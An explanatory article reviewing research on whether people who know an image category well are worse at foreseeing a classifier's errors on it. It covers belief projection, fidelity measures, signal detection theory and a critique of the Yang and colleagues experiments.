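# Does familiarity with a category make people miss a classifier's errors on it?

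## What the question means and how it is measured

A classifier is a system that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several categories. Engineers have built classifiers for plants, mushrooms, skin lesions and mammograms. All of them sometimes pick the wrong category, so the people who work with one need some sense of where it will go wrong. A trial from an experiment in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) shows why that can be hard. The participant sees a photograph of a barn, which the classifier has labelled "flagpole". Without seeing that label, the participant must guess whether the classifier chose "barn" or "flagpole". The natural guess for someone who plainly sees a barn is "barn", which is wrong.

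Yang and colleagues predicted that people who know a category well are more likely to miss a classifier's errors on it. They start from belief projection, in which people predict another agent's judgement by assuming it matches their own. If people do this, familiarity with a category should make them better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors, a pattern called the familiarity interaction. The expectation claim, which often accompanies it, is that people think a classifier is more likely to be right on categories they find easy themselves. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other, because the familiarity interaction is about how accurate people's predictions are and the expectation claim is about what people believe.

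### Scoring a forecast

A model hit is a case in which the classifier's label is the true one. A model error is a case in which it is not. Both terms describe the classifier, whatever the person thinks. Suppose that a classifier labels ten photographs, each of a barn or a flagpole, and that someone forecasts every label before seeing it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Trial | Photograph shows | Classifier's label | Outcome | Person's forecast | Forecast matches label? |
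|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | barn | barn | model hit | barn | yes |
| 2 | barn | flagpole | model error | barn | no |
| 3 | flagpole | flagpole | model hit | flagpole | yes |
| 4 | barn | barn | model hit | barn | yes |
| 5 | flagpole | barn | model error | flagpole | no |
| 6 | flagpole | flagpole | model hit | barn | no |
| 7 | barn | barn | model hit | barn | yes |
| 8 | barn | flagpole | model error | flagpole | yes |
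| 9 | flagpole | flagpole | model hit | flagpole | yes |
| 10 | barn | flagpole | model error | barn | no |

Fidelity is how often the person's forecast matches the label the classifier gave, which in this example is 6 times out of 10 (60%). Sensitivity is fidelity on the model hits, the cases the classifier got right (5 out of 6, or 83%). Specificity is fidelity on the model errors, the cases it got wrong (1 out of 4, or 25%).

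Own accuracy, which is how often a person's own label for an item is correct, measures how well the person knows barns. None of these figures measures it, and it requires a separate question that not every experiment asks. The person in the table might label all ten photographs correctly and still reach a fidelity of only 60%. In trial 6, for instance, they might recognize the flagpole but forecast "barn" because they suspect that a shed in the background will mislead the classifier.

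Overall fidelity can be the same for someone who foresees a classifier's error and someone who foresees none. Yang and colleagues describe some idealised forecasters for comparison. One who picks labels at random scores 50% on fidelity, sensitivity and specificity, and one who understands the classifier perfectly scores 100% on each. One who always knows the true label and always projects it onto the classifier has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. On the ten trials above, this last forecaster would have a fidelity of 60%, the same as the person in the table, who did foresee an error. Fidelity also depends on the mix of trials. With two model errors for every model hit, the mix Yang and colleagues used, the projecting forecaster would have a fidelity of 33%. With 95 model hits in every 100 trials, it would be 95%.

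### What counts as familiarity

Familiarity is, broadly, how well a person knows a category, but researchers measure different things under that name. One is exposure, or how often the person has encountered the category. Peters and Scharlau (2025) use the word this way in *Interacting with fallible AI*. One of their tasks used real and AI-generated pictures of faces and everyday objects, and they describe the real ones as highly familiar because people see such images all the time. Another used coloured geometric forms that were new to everyone.

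Exposure to a category does not guarantee that a person can tell it from a similar one. Yang and colleagues use the example of Yorkshire and silky terriers, and someone may see a Yorkshire terrier every morning without knowing how the two breeds differ. Conversely, a short course can teach people to separate two categories they have never seen before. Peters and Scharlau used a course of this kind, giving participants worked examples of geometric forms and then practice with feedback.

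The familiarity score of Yang and colleagues measures whether people think they can tell two categories apart. Seven raters went through the trials and marked each one as familiar if they thought they could match the two category labels to the images correctly, but nobody tested whether they could. The score for a pair of categories is the average of those marks, so a pair that five of the seven raters call familiar gets about 0.71. Because the ratings came from a separate study from the forecasting, the score describes the pair of categories and not the person making the forecast. A participant who breeds terriers and a participant who has never owned a dog get the same score for the same pair. Comparing easy pairs with hard pairs is therefore different from comparing a dog breeder with a novice, even though both differences are called familiarity.

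Professional expertise involves more than familiarity with a category. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, draw on a set of colonoscopy cases in which the experts had at least five years' experience with the procedure. Years in a job bring exposure and, ideally, the ability to tell similar cases apart. They may also bring a habit of double-checking, a fear of particular mistakes, and memories of cases a colleague got wrong. If experts and novices respond differently to a classifier, any of these could be the reason. In another analysis, Berger and colleagues sort people into thirds by their accuracy without AI advice, a tested measure that may not match years of practice.

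All of these concern the category. Peters and Scharlau ask separately about knowledge of the classifier, at the end of their experiment, with questions about AI-supported image classification and AI applications in general. An engineer might know that a certain network tends to answer "flagpole" whenever something thin sticks up from a roof but know little about terriers, while a dog breeder may never have used a classifier. Knowing how the classifier tends to err should help a person foresee its errors, which is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues predict for knowing the category. If the two kinds of knowledge rise together in an experiment, their effects could cancel out, and the experiment could show no effect even though both matter.

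### Forecasting an answer and checking one

In a forecasting task, such as the barn trial, people predict the classifier's answer before seeing it. Yang and colleagues told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes, and asked them to guess which of two labels the robot would choose for each photograph. Participants did not learn after each trial whether they had guessed right.

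In a checking task, people see the classifier's answer and accept or reject it. This is much closer to what a dermatologist does with a diagnostic program than predicting the classifier's answer is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured the two abilities separately, testing how well people could simulate a model's predictions and how well they could detect and correct for its sizeable mistakes.

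In the barn example, knowing barns makes a person worse at forecasting the classifier's error but better able to spot it once the label is shown. A person who knows barns has no reason to think of flagpoles, so they forecast "barn" and are wrong about the classifier. Someone who has hardly ever seen a barn, unsure what the building is, might forecast "flagpole" about half the time and be right. When both are shown the classifier's label, "flagpole", the person who knows barns can look at the photograph and reject the label at once, while the other person has little to go on. Whether people actually use their knowledge this way has to be tested, since they may also defer to the label.

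Over-reliance means accepting a classifier's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its answer when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe more than one way of counting these cases in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance. Suppose a person labels a barn "flagpole", then sees the classifier's label, also "flagpole", and keeps their answer. A looser count calls this over-reliance because the final answer matches the classifier's wrong one. A stricter count leaves it out because the classifier changed nothing, and includes only people who began with "barn" and switched to "flagpole". Some studies report the counterpart to the strict count, called relative self-reliance. Among cases in which the person began right and the classifier was wrong, it is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

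The stricter count only works if people commit to their own label before they see the classifier's. This extra step is worthwhile when studying familiarity because people who do not know barns will make more mistakes of their own. Some of those mistakes will match the classifier's, and the looser count includes all of these matches as over-reliance. Unfamiliar people could therefore look more over-reliant even if the classifier's labels influenced nobody.

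### Too much trust and missed errors

A person can miss a classifier's errors without trusting it too much. Under-detection means only that the classifier made errors and the person did not foresee or catch them. Over-trust is a state of mind, either a belief that the classifier is better than it is or a willingness to rely on it more than it deserves. Peters and Scharlau define trust in AI as the willingness to rely on it, in the expectation that this will help a person reach a goal under risk and uncertainty. Raees and Papangelis likewise treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record.

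People can miss a classifier's errors without over-trusting it. In a checking task, someone who cannot tell the two terriers apart may dislike and distrust the classifier but still accept the wrong breed because nothing about the label looks off. Missed errors are an even worse measure of trust in a forecasting task with two options. Suppose that a classifier correctly labels 55% of barn photographs, that Maria believes exactly this, and that Tom believes the figure is 99%. Neither can tell from the photographs which ones the classifier will get wrong, so the best prediction for both is always "barn". Both end up with a specificity of 0% on barns, although only Tom over-trusts the classifier. Low specificity is therefore weak evidence of how strongly people expect the classifier to be right, and a direct test of the expectation claim needs a measure of the belief itself, such as a stated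 probability.

### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards "right"

Someone who accepts nearly all of a classifier's correct labels may be good at telling correct labels from wrong ones, or may accept nearly every label. Signal detection theory can distinguish these two cases. Radar researchers developed it in the early 1950s, according to *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015). In this theory, every label gives a checker some impression of rightness. Correct labels tend to give a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap like neighboring bell curves. The checker accepts any label whose impression is stronger than a threshold called the criterion.

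Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. Response bias, written c, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from two observed rates. Let H be the share of correct labels that the person accepts (the hit rate) and F the share of wrong labels that the person accepts (the false alarm rate). Then:

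d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting. The "hit" in "hit rate" refers to the person's response, not to a model hit.

Here are three imaginary checkers, each of whom sees 100 correct labels and 100 wrong ones.

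| Checker | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 98 | 50 | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Carl | 90 | 90 | 0.00 | −1.28 |

Ana and Ben are about equally good at telling correct labels from wrong ones, but Ben misses three times as many errors because he is more inclined to assume a label is correct. Carl accepts more correct labels than Ana, but he can't tell correct labels from wrong ones at all. Ben could catch more errors by being stricter, though he would also reject more correct labels. If Carl were stricter, he would only be trading missed errors for wrongly rejected labels.

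Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* that d′ does not depend on where a person sets the criterion, which people can shift in response to the penalties and rewards for each outcome. The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Nartker and colleagues therefore add 0.5 to every cell of the response table before computing the rates.

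Comparing these figures across studies requires care because researchers define the signal differently. Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal, as in the example above. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to detecting errors, so a tendency to say "yes" there means a tendency to report a fault. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, separate judging the case from judging the system's advice, and their d′ describes how well people judge the case. Much of this literature calls d′ "sensitivity", but it is a different quantity from fidelity on model hits.

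The same arithmetic works for forecasts. If a person knows the true labels, forecasting the true label amounts to saying that the classifier will be right, so H equals sensitivity and F equals one minus specificity. For the person in the ten-trial table, H is 83% and F is 75%, which gives a d′ of about 0.3 and a c of about −0.8. On these figures, the person can hardly tell model hits from model errors and leans strongly towards "right", though ten trials are far too few for a real estimate. The familiarity interaction is a shift in c. When sensitivity rises and specificity falls, H and F both rise, so c must become more negative, while d′ may rise or fall.

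A forecast of the classifier's label shows whether a person expects an error only if that person knows the true label, a condition that fails for unfamiliar categories. Someone who mistakes a barn for a flagpole and forecasts "flagpole" is counted as predicting an error, even though they expected the classifier to be right.

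## Why familiarity should help on correct answers and hurt on errors

People who know nothing specific about a classifier can still predict its answer by deciding what the picture shows and assuming the classifier will agree. They expect it to be right on pictures they find easy and are less sure about pictures they find hard. Familiar categories are easier to tell apart, so people should expect correct answers on them more often. Someone who expects a correct answer predicts the true label, which matches the classifier's label only when the classifier is right. Familiarity should therefore raise sensitivity (accuracy in predicting the classifier's correct answers) and lower specificity (accuracy in predicting its errors).

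Yang and colleagues illustrate this reasoning with a photograph of a Yorkshire terrier that the classifier has labelled "silky terrier". Someone who knows dogs can easily tell the two breeds apart, expects the classifier to get it right, and forecasts "Yorkshire terrier". Someone who doesn't know dogs struggles to tell them apart and, Yang and colleagues suggest, is more willing to consider that the classifier has made a mistake. This person is more likely to forecast "silky terrier", though they may do so only because they have mistaken the breed themselves.

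### Where belief projection comes from

Simulation theory holds that people understand others by consulting themselves. The idea is older, but the philosopher Robert Gordon, in *Folk Psychology as Simulation* (1986), and Jane Heal, in an article of the same year, gave it its modern form. On this theory, a chess player guesses an opponent's next move by imagining being in the opponent's place, deciding what to do there, and attributing that decision to the opponent. The main competing view holds that the player relies instead on tacit knowledge of how minds work.

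According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), simulation theorists hold that people attribute their own current state of mind to others by default and adjust only when they notice a relevant difference. Adjusting takes effort because they have to keep their own beliefs out of the simulation. Simulation theorists therefore expect egocentric errors, such as assuming that other people know what we know. In the barn trial, the forecaster would have to set aside the fact that the photograph plainly shows a barn and ask how it could be mistaken for a flagpole.

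Whether this applies to a neural network is less clear. Daniel Dennett argued against simulation theory that if he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends entirely on his knowledge of physics. Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that simulating a radically different system requires a theory of it, but humans are similar enough to simulate each other without one. By that standard, an image classifier seems more like the bridge than the chess opponent, so simulating it should often give the wrong answer.

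But the first premise is about what people do, and they may simulate a classifier even if simulation works badly. Later in the same debate, defenders of simulation theory pointed out that people can simulate a system without believing it is similar to them. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, cite evidence that people treat computers as social agents and attribute personalities to them. They infer that people project their own beliefs onto a classifier rather than treat it as a complete unknown.

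The best-known evidence of projection between people is the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice think it is more common than people who choose differently do. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories, each ending in a choice. In one, a man asks a shopper about a supermarket, then says the answer was filmed and asks to use it in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would agree, then gave their own choice. Those who would sign the release estimated 76% on average, and those who would refuse estimated 57%. Averaged over the four stories, students who chose the first option thought that 66% of their peers would choose it too, while students who rejected it thought that 49% would.

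Both groups in the supermarket story expected most people to sign, and the refusers' own choice only lowered their estimate. This is much weaker projection than that of the idealised forecaster, who always projects. *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári) reports that a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests found an effect of moderate size. It lists several possible explanations: people may spend their time with others who resemble them, like to think of their own behaviour as normal, or find their own choice easier to bring to mind than the alternative. The last applies most easily to a classifier, since people don't form their impression of classifiers by spending time with ones that resemble them.

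A bigger difference between the supermarket and barn examples is that signing a release is a matter of preference, while "barn" is the correct answer. Someone who predicts that a stranger will share their preference is projecting. A person who predicts that a classifier will say "barn" might also be projecting, or might just think that classifiers are good at recognizing barns.

### A model of the two-label choice

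A simple model shows how much of the familiarity interaction follows from knowing the right answer. Let *a* be own accuracy, the chance that a person labels a picture correctly. Let *q* be the chance that the person forecasts that the classifier will choose the same label they did. Since there are only two labels, anyone who doesn't forecast their own label must forecast the other one.

On a model hit, the person can match the classifier's label by labelling the picture correctly and forecasting that label, which happens with probability *qa*. They can also match it by labelling the picture wrongly and forecasting the opposite of what they think, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*). So:

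fidelity on model hits = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

On a model error, the classifier's label is the false one, so the forecasts that would have matched on a hit now miss:

fidelity on model errors = 1 − [*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)]

Suppose that, on any picture, a person has an 80% chance of predicting that the classifier's label will match their own. Suppose also that they label 95% of pictures correctly when the two categories are familiar and 60% when they are unfamiliar.

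| Pair of categories | Own accuracy (*a*) | Chance of forecasting own label (*q*) | Fidelity on model hits | Fidelity on model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 80% | 77% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar | 60% | 80% | 56% | 44% |

For the familiar pair, for example, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. Fidelity on hits is 21 percentage points higher for the familiar pair than for the unfamiliar one, and fidelity on errors is 21 points lower. These opposite effects are the familiarity interaction.

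The first formula can also be written as ½ + 2(*q* − ½)(*a* − ½), which shows when the pattern should appear. If *q* is above one half, higher own accuracy helps on hits and hurts on errors. If *q* is one half, the forecast is unrelated to what the person thinks the picture shows, and fidelity stays at 50% however well they know the category. If *q* is below one half, because the person usually forecasts against their own judgement, the pattern reverses. So the model needs only a fairly weak form of projection, in which people forecast their own label more often than not.

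Whether familiarity raises or lowers a person's overall fidelity depends on how often the classifier is wrong, even if the person's way of forecasting stays the same. When the classifier makes two errors for every correct answer, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the person in the table has an overall fidelity of 41% on the familiar pair and 48% on the unfamiliar one. When the classifier is correct in 95 of every 100 trials, the figures are 74% and 55%.

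The model assumes that the pictures the classifier gets wrong are no harder for people than the ones it gets right. If that were true, sensitivity and specificity would add up to 100%. For participants in Yang and colleagues' study who saw no explanations, the sum was about 118%, so they chose the true label less often on errors than on hits. They may have found those pictures harder, or foreseen some of the mistakes. The model can allow for harder pictures by using a separate value of *a* for errors, and the interaction still follows as long as familiarity raises people's own accuracy on both kinds of picture.

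### The same pattern without the expectation

In the worked example, *q* is 80% for both pairs. Imagine a person who believes that the classifier is right 80% of the time on every category there is. They take their own label to be the truth and forecast it four times out of five. This person sees no difference in the classifier's reliability between easy and hard categories, and still produces the familiarity interaction. Knowing the category has only told them which label is true. (If they wanted as many matches as possible, they would forecast their own label every time, and the interaction would be larger still.)

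The familiarity interaction alone is therefore not evidence for the expectation claim. If people think the classifier is more reliable on easy categories, and this belief affects their forecasts, *q* should rise with familiarity. But fidelity scores alone can't show whether *q* rises, because different combinations of *a* and *q* lead to the same scores. Here are two invented groups of forecasters.

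| Group | Pair of categories | Own accuracy (*a*) | Chance of forecasting own label (*q*) | Fidelity on model hits | Fidelity on model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust varies | Familiar | 95% | 90% | 86% | 14% |
| Trust varies | Unfamiliar | 60% | 70% | 54% | 46% |
| Trust is constant | Familiar | 95% | 90% | 86% | 14% |
| Trust is constant | Unfamiliar | 55% | 90% | 54% | 46% |

The first group backs its own labels less often on the unfamiliar pair. The second backs its own labels equally often on every pair but labels the unfamiliar pair slightly less accurately. The two groups' forecasts are equally good in every cell, so a researcher could tell the groups apart only by asking people in both what they think the pictures show.

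Yang and colleagues did not ask this. In one analysis they used the true label as a stand-in for what participants thought, because people are very accurate on ImageNet, the photo collection the pictures came from. If participants knew every true label, *a* would always be 100%, so familiarity could have an effect only through *q*, and the interaction would be good evidence of changing expectations. But the stand-in is least believable for unfamiliar categories, where people often can't tell which label is true, and the comparison depends on those categories. In another analysis they estimated participants' own accuracy from their unaided forecasts, reasoning that people project. Because that analysis assumes people project, it can't test whether they do.

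The same difficulty affects the formal theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto. They treat belief projection as a Bayesian prior, P(*c* | **x**), the probability a person gives to the classifier choosing label *c* for image **x** before seeing any explanation. An explanation then shifts this probability by Bayes' rule. To measure the prior, they had 41 people predict a classifier's labels for 89 images without any help. The classifier had been right on only 30 of the images, but participants predicted the true label on 73% of trials. Yang, Folke and Shafto describe this as consistent with belief projection, because people seem to expect the classifier to be right on a task they find easy themselves.

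However, the 73% comes from forecasts, and nobody recorded how these participants would have labeled the images themselves. Under the model above, they forecast their own label about 76% of the time if their own accuracy was 95%, and about 88% of the time if it was 80%. The 73% is also an average over all the images, so it does not show whether people expected more correct answers on the easy ones.

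Even if *q* rose with familiarity, people's opinion of the classifier might not have changed, because they may doubt their own label as well as the classifier's. Suppose someone believes that the classifier is right 80% of the time on both pairs, and knows that their own labels are right 95% of the time on the familiar pair and 60% on the unfamiliar pair. They should then expect the classifier's label to match theirs 77% of the time on the familiar pair and 56% on the unfamiliar one. If they forecast their own label in those proportions, *q* will be much higher on the familiar pair, even though they think the classifier is equally accurate on both.

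The expectation claim can also be true when *q* doesn't rise. Someone who projects completely will always forecast their own label, so *q* is already 100% on every category. But this person should still think the classifier more likely to be right about barns than about terriers, because they expect it to agree with them and are surer of their own labels for barns. Only asking people directly about easy and hard items would show this difference.

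### Projection and its rivals

Belief projection is one explanation of why people forecast the label they think is true. Another is that they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Saying what a photograph shows is easier than predicting how an unfamiliar network will label it. A participant going through 150 trials for a small payment may just name what each photograph shows, without forming any belief about the classifier, and their answers would look exactly like complete projection.

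Swapping the question in this way is close to a version of simulation theory. Gordon held that to find out whether someone believes something, we imagine being that person and ask whether the thing is true. He called this the "ascent routine" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But Gordon's simulator asks the question from the other person's point of view and can adjust for what that person doesn't know. Someone who has swapped the question considers only their own point of view. If they learned that the classifier often confuses barns with flagpoles, they would have no reason to change their answers, whereas someone trying to predict the classifier would.

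In an experiment on snacks, people's own preferences influenced their answers even when the task didn't mention another person. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, first measured which snacks participants preferred. Then 31 participants learned which snack another person had chosen from each of 20 pairs, with feedback that was correct 80% of the time. They made more errors when the other person's preferences differed from their own, even in the last 10 of the 30 trials for each pair, when they had stopped improving. Another 30 participants did the same task but were told only that each pair had a correct item. Their own preferences affected their answers in much the same way.

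The second group didn't think they were predicting a person, so they can't have been projecting their tastes onto one. A similar pull towards one's own answer might explain people's forecasts of a classifier even if they don't simulate it. This pull did not fully explain the snack-choosers' answers, though. On the first trial for each pair, before any feedback, those who knew they were predicting a person did better than the others, apparently because they also used what they knew about which snacks are popular. Letting one's own preferences influence the answers is not necessarily a mistake, since it improved performance on average in simulations by Tarantola and colleagues.

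The 73% figure is a reason to doubt that everyone in the later image experiment was answering "what is this?". If participants could label nearly all of the images correctly, they must have forecast something other than their own label fairly often. Some may have been trying to guess where the classifier would fail, and others may have been clicking carelessly.

A third possibility is that people believe classifiers are usually right, and equally so on easy and hard items. They would still need their own label to predict the classifier's answer, since expecting it to be correct doesn't help someone who doesn't know the correct answer. The familiarity interaction would therefore still occur, but the expectation claim would be false.

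In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found something like this belief among people answering trivia questions. Participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. The third of participants who never learned how anyone had done expected another person to beat their own score by 0.8 points on average and an AI system to beat it by 3.0. They lowered their estimate for another person when they thought they had done badly on a set, but their estimates for the AI system stayed at a similar level however well they thought they had done.

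This counts against projection, which predicts that people will expect the AI system to struggle with the same sets they did. Kelly and colleagues also compared statistical models of how the other participants, who did receive feedback, made their estimates. In the best model for estimates of another person, participants assumed that the same sets were hard for both of them but that their abilities could differ. For estimates of the AI system, the best model had no link to participants' views of themselves, though it did only slightly better than the model with shared difficulty. The worst model, in which participants saw the AI system as having the same abilities and difficulties as themselves, did worse than random guessing.

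People may also trust an AI system over their own judgement. In *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025), participants who reviewed an AI's answers to questions about the physical world often assumed that even its wrong answers were accurate. When they disagreed with it, they sometimes doubted themselves or looked for a reason it might be right. Simple projection does not explain this, since they were deferring to the AI's answers over their own. However, they had already seen those answers, so they were not forecasting.

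Answering trivia questions is also very different from recognizing a barn in a photograph. People expect computers to recall facts better than they can themselves, and many of the participants probably found the questions hard. Most people recognize a barn easily and have no particular reason to think a machine would do it better. They might rely on a general belief that computers are competent when they can't answer a question themselves, but trust their own judgement when they can easily see the answer.

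## The image-classification experiment that tested the prediction

Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 25 who spent less than a second per trial. The other 631 each made 150 forecasts, which took about 15 minutes and paid $2.50. Every trial had the same format as the barn trial.

The 15 groups of participants saw different things on the screen. Only 76 people saw the photograph and the names of the two categories with no explanation. The other 555 also saw an explanation, such as example photographs or a map of the image regions that mattered most to the classifier. For 213 of these 555, the labels read "Category A" and "Category B", so they had to work out from the examples what the categories were. The responses of the 76 people without explanations show unaided forecasting most clearly, but the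 main results on familiarity come from all 631 participants.

### How the trials were made

The classifier was a modified version of ResNet-50, a neural network for recognizing images. Its top answer was right 53% of the time when it chose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories. For the experiment, Yang and colleagues used a version that chose among only 100 categories.

Yang and colleagues picked those 100 categories to cover a wide range of difficulty. They drew 25 at random from the 100 categories on which the classifier was most accurate, and 25 from the 100 on which it was least accurate. The remaining 50 came from the categories that the classifier most easily confused with these 50. They then sampled 50 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and 100 that it had mislabelled.

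Participants chose between the true label and one alternative. When the classifier was right, the alternative was one of the two categories most easily confused with the true one. When it was wrong, the alternative was the label it had chosen, which made its errors easier to predict than they would be in ordinary use. A participant who suspected a mistake about the barn didn't have to guess which of 99 wrong labels the classifier had picked, because "flagpole" was the only alternative on the screen.

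Each participant completed one of two sets of 150 trials. The seven familiarity raters went through all 300 trials, which gave a score for each of 167 category pairs. A barn with "flagpole" as the alternative and a flagpole with "barn" as the alternative count as different pairs.

### Forecasts without an explanation

The table compares the 76 people who saw no explanation with the three idealised forecasters.

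| Forecaster | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Understands the classifier perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knows the true label and always projects it | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Participants without explanations | 85.26% | 32.54% | 49.83% |

Participants predicted the classifier's correct answers far better than its errors. Their overall fidelity was no better than chance, but they were not guessing, since guesses would have been equally accurate on both. They chose the true label on 85% of the trials the classifier got right and 67% of those it got wrong, or about 73% of all trials.

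Yang and colleagues conclude that participants behaved most like the projecting forecaster. Participants did choose the true label more often than chance, but their rate of 73% is only about halfway between the random guesser's 50% and the projecting forecaster's 100%.

The gap between hits and errors reappeared in the later experiment by Yang, Folke and Shafto, who had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Their 41 participants without explanations had a fidelity of about 86% on hits and 33% on errors, almost the same as before. Easier categories can't explain the gap, because the hits and errors came from the same 30 categories. For each category, the researchers chose one photograph that the classifier had labelled correctly and two that it had labelled wrongly, though they later dropped one of the 90 trials. They did not measure familiarity, so their experiment can't show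 whether the gap is wider for familiar categories.

### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

The evidence comes from two regressions in the earlier paper, one on the classifier's hits and one on its errors. Each estimates how the odds of a correct forecast change with the familiarity score, adjusting for what was on the screen and for the classifier's accuracy on the category it chose. As Yang and colleagues had predicted, the odds rose with familiarity on hits (coefficient 1.10) and fell on errors (−0.92).

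These coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the number by which the odds multiply when the score rises from 0 (none of the seven raters called the pair familiar) to 1 (all seven did). The odds ratio is about 3.0 on hits and 0.40 on errors.

The size of the change in percentage points depends on the starting point. Suppose that people forecast 70% of hits and 45% of errors correctly on the least familiar pairs. (Both figures are assumptions.)

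| Trials | Fidelity on least familiar pairs | Odds | Odds ratio | New odds | Fidelity on most familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hits | 70% | 2.33 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 88% |
| Model errors | 45% | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 25% |

With these starting points, a person who predicts nearly half of the classifier's errors on unfamiliar pairs predicts only a quarter of them on familiar ones. The difference is smaller for most comparisons between two pairs. Each additional rater who calls a pair familiar multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by about 1.17 when the classifier is right and 0.88 when it is wrong.

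Both coefficients pool all 15 groups, so most of the forecasts came from people who had seen an explanation. The explanations weakened the link with familiarity, so it was probably stronger among the 76 people who saw none. The pooled figures also include the 213 people who never saw the category names. Someone who knows a lot about barns can make less use of that knowledge when choosing between "Category A" and "Category B".

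### Categories on which the classifier is accurate

Yang and colleagues also looked at category accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the category it chose (flagpoles, in the barn trial). If the categories that are easy for the classifier are also easy for people, one might expect high category accuracy to work like familiarity and make errors harder to foresee.

Among participants who saw example photographs, fidelity on errors rose with category accuracy (coefficient 0.59), so familiarity with a category did not make them miss the classifier's errors on it. The main text appears to report the opposite for the group without explanations. It gives a coefficient of 1.74 on hits and an interaction of −2.57 between category accuracy and the classifier's correctness, which seems to imply a coefficient of −0.83 on errors.

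The sign changes because that analysis treats participants' forecasts as their own labels and measures how often these match the truth. When the classifier makes an error, a forecast that matches the truth doesn't match the classifier's label, so a coefficient of −0.83 for matching the truth becomes +0.83 for fidelity, which is matching the classifier's label. Yang and colleagues confirm this in their supplement, where the coefficient for fidelity on errors is 0.81 in the group without explanations. In both groups, therefore, people were better at forecasting an error when the classifier was generally accurate on the label it had wrongly chosen.

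(The supplement also gives a figure of 0.92 for hits, which looks inconsistent with 1.74, because fidelity and matching the truth are the same thing on a hit. The most likely explanation is that 0.92 is the amount by which the coefficient on hits exceeds the one on errors. Adding 0.81 and 0.92 gives 1.73.)

This result counts somewhat against a simple version of the idea that easy categories hide errors, but it does not fairly test the familiarity interaction. When the classifier makes an error, category accuracy refers to the wrong label it gave, not to the object in the photograph. If a classifier that is usually good at flagpoles calls a barn a flagpole, the picture may well contain something that looks like a flagpole, such as a weathervane on the roof. People can see it too, and some will guess that it misled the classifier.

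### The fall on errors and the rise on hits

Every error trial offered only the true label and the classifier's label, so fidelity on errors is exactly one minus the share of forecasts that name the true label. The drop in fidelity on errors is therefore not a separate confirmation of belief projection beyond the rise on hits.

A coefficient of −0.92 for fidelity on errors is therefore equivalent to a coefficient of +0.92 for choosing the true label. Familiarity multiplied the odds of choosing the true label by 3.0 on hits and by 2.5 on errors. The whole interaction arises because people chose the true label more often on pairs that the raters thought were easy, whether or not the classifier had got the photograph right.

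Despite this point, the interaction still describes how well people forecast. Someone who has to predict this classifier's answers will miss more of its errors on the familiar pairs. Yang and colleagues also treat the interaction as support for the expectation claim, but constant expectations can produce the same figures, as in the two-label model.

Participants who forecast their own label nine times out of ten on every pair would produce the assumed figures in the table above if they were more accurate themselves on familiar pairs. Their own accuracy would rise from 75% on the least familiar pairs to 97% on the most familiar ones when the classifier was right, and from 56% to 82% when it was wrong. These accuracies are believable for a task that ranges from near-identical terriers to barns and flagpoles.

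### What participants thought the photographs showed

Yang and colleagues did not collect participants' own labels. The true label is probably a poor substitute for those labels on the error trials, because photographs that a classifier mislabels are often harder for people too.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people who could not see a model's predictions labelled 66.3% of images correctly when the model had been right but only 50.5% when it had been wrong, a drop of 16 points. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the share of forecasts naming the true label was 18 points lower when the classifier was wrong than when it was right. Harder photographs could account for most or all of this difference, even if participants foresaw none of the classifier's mistakes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different images.

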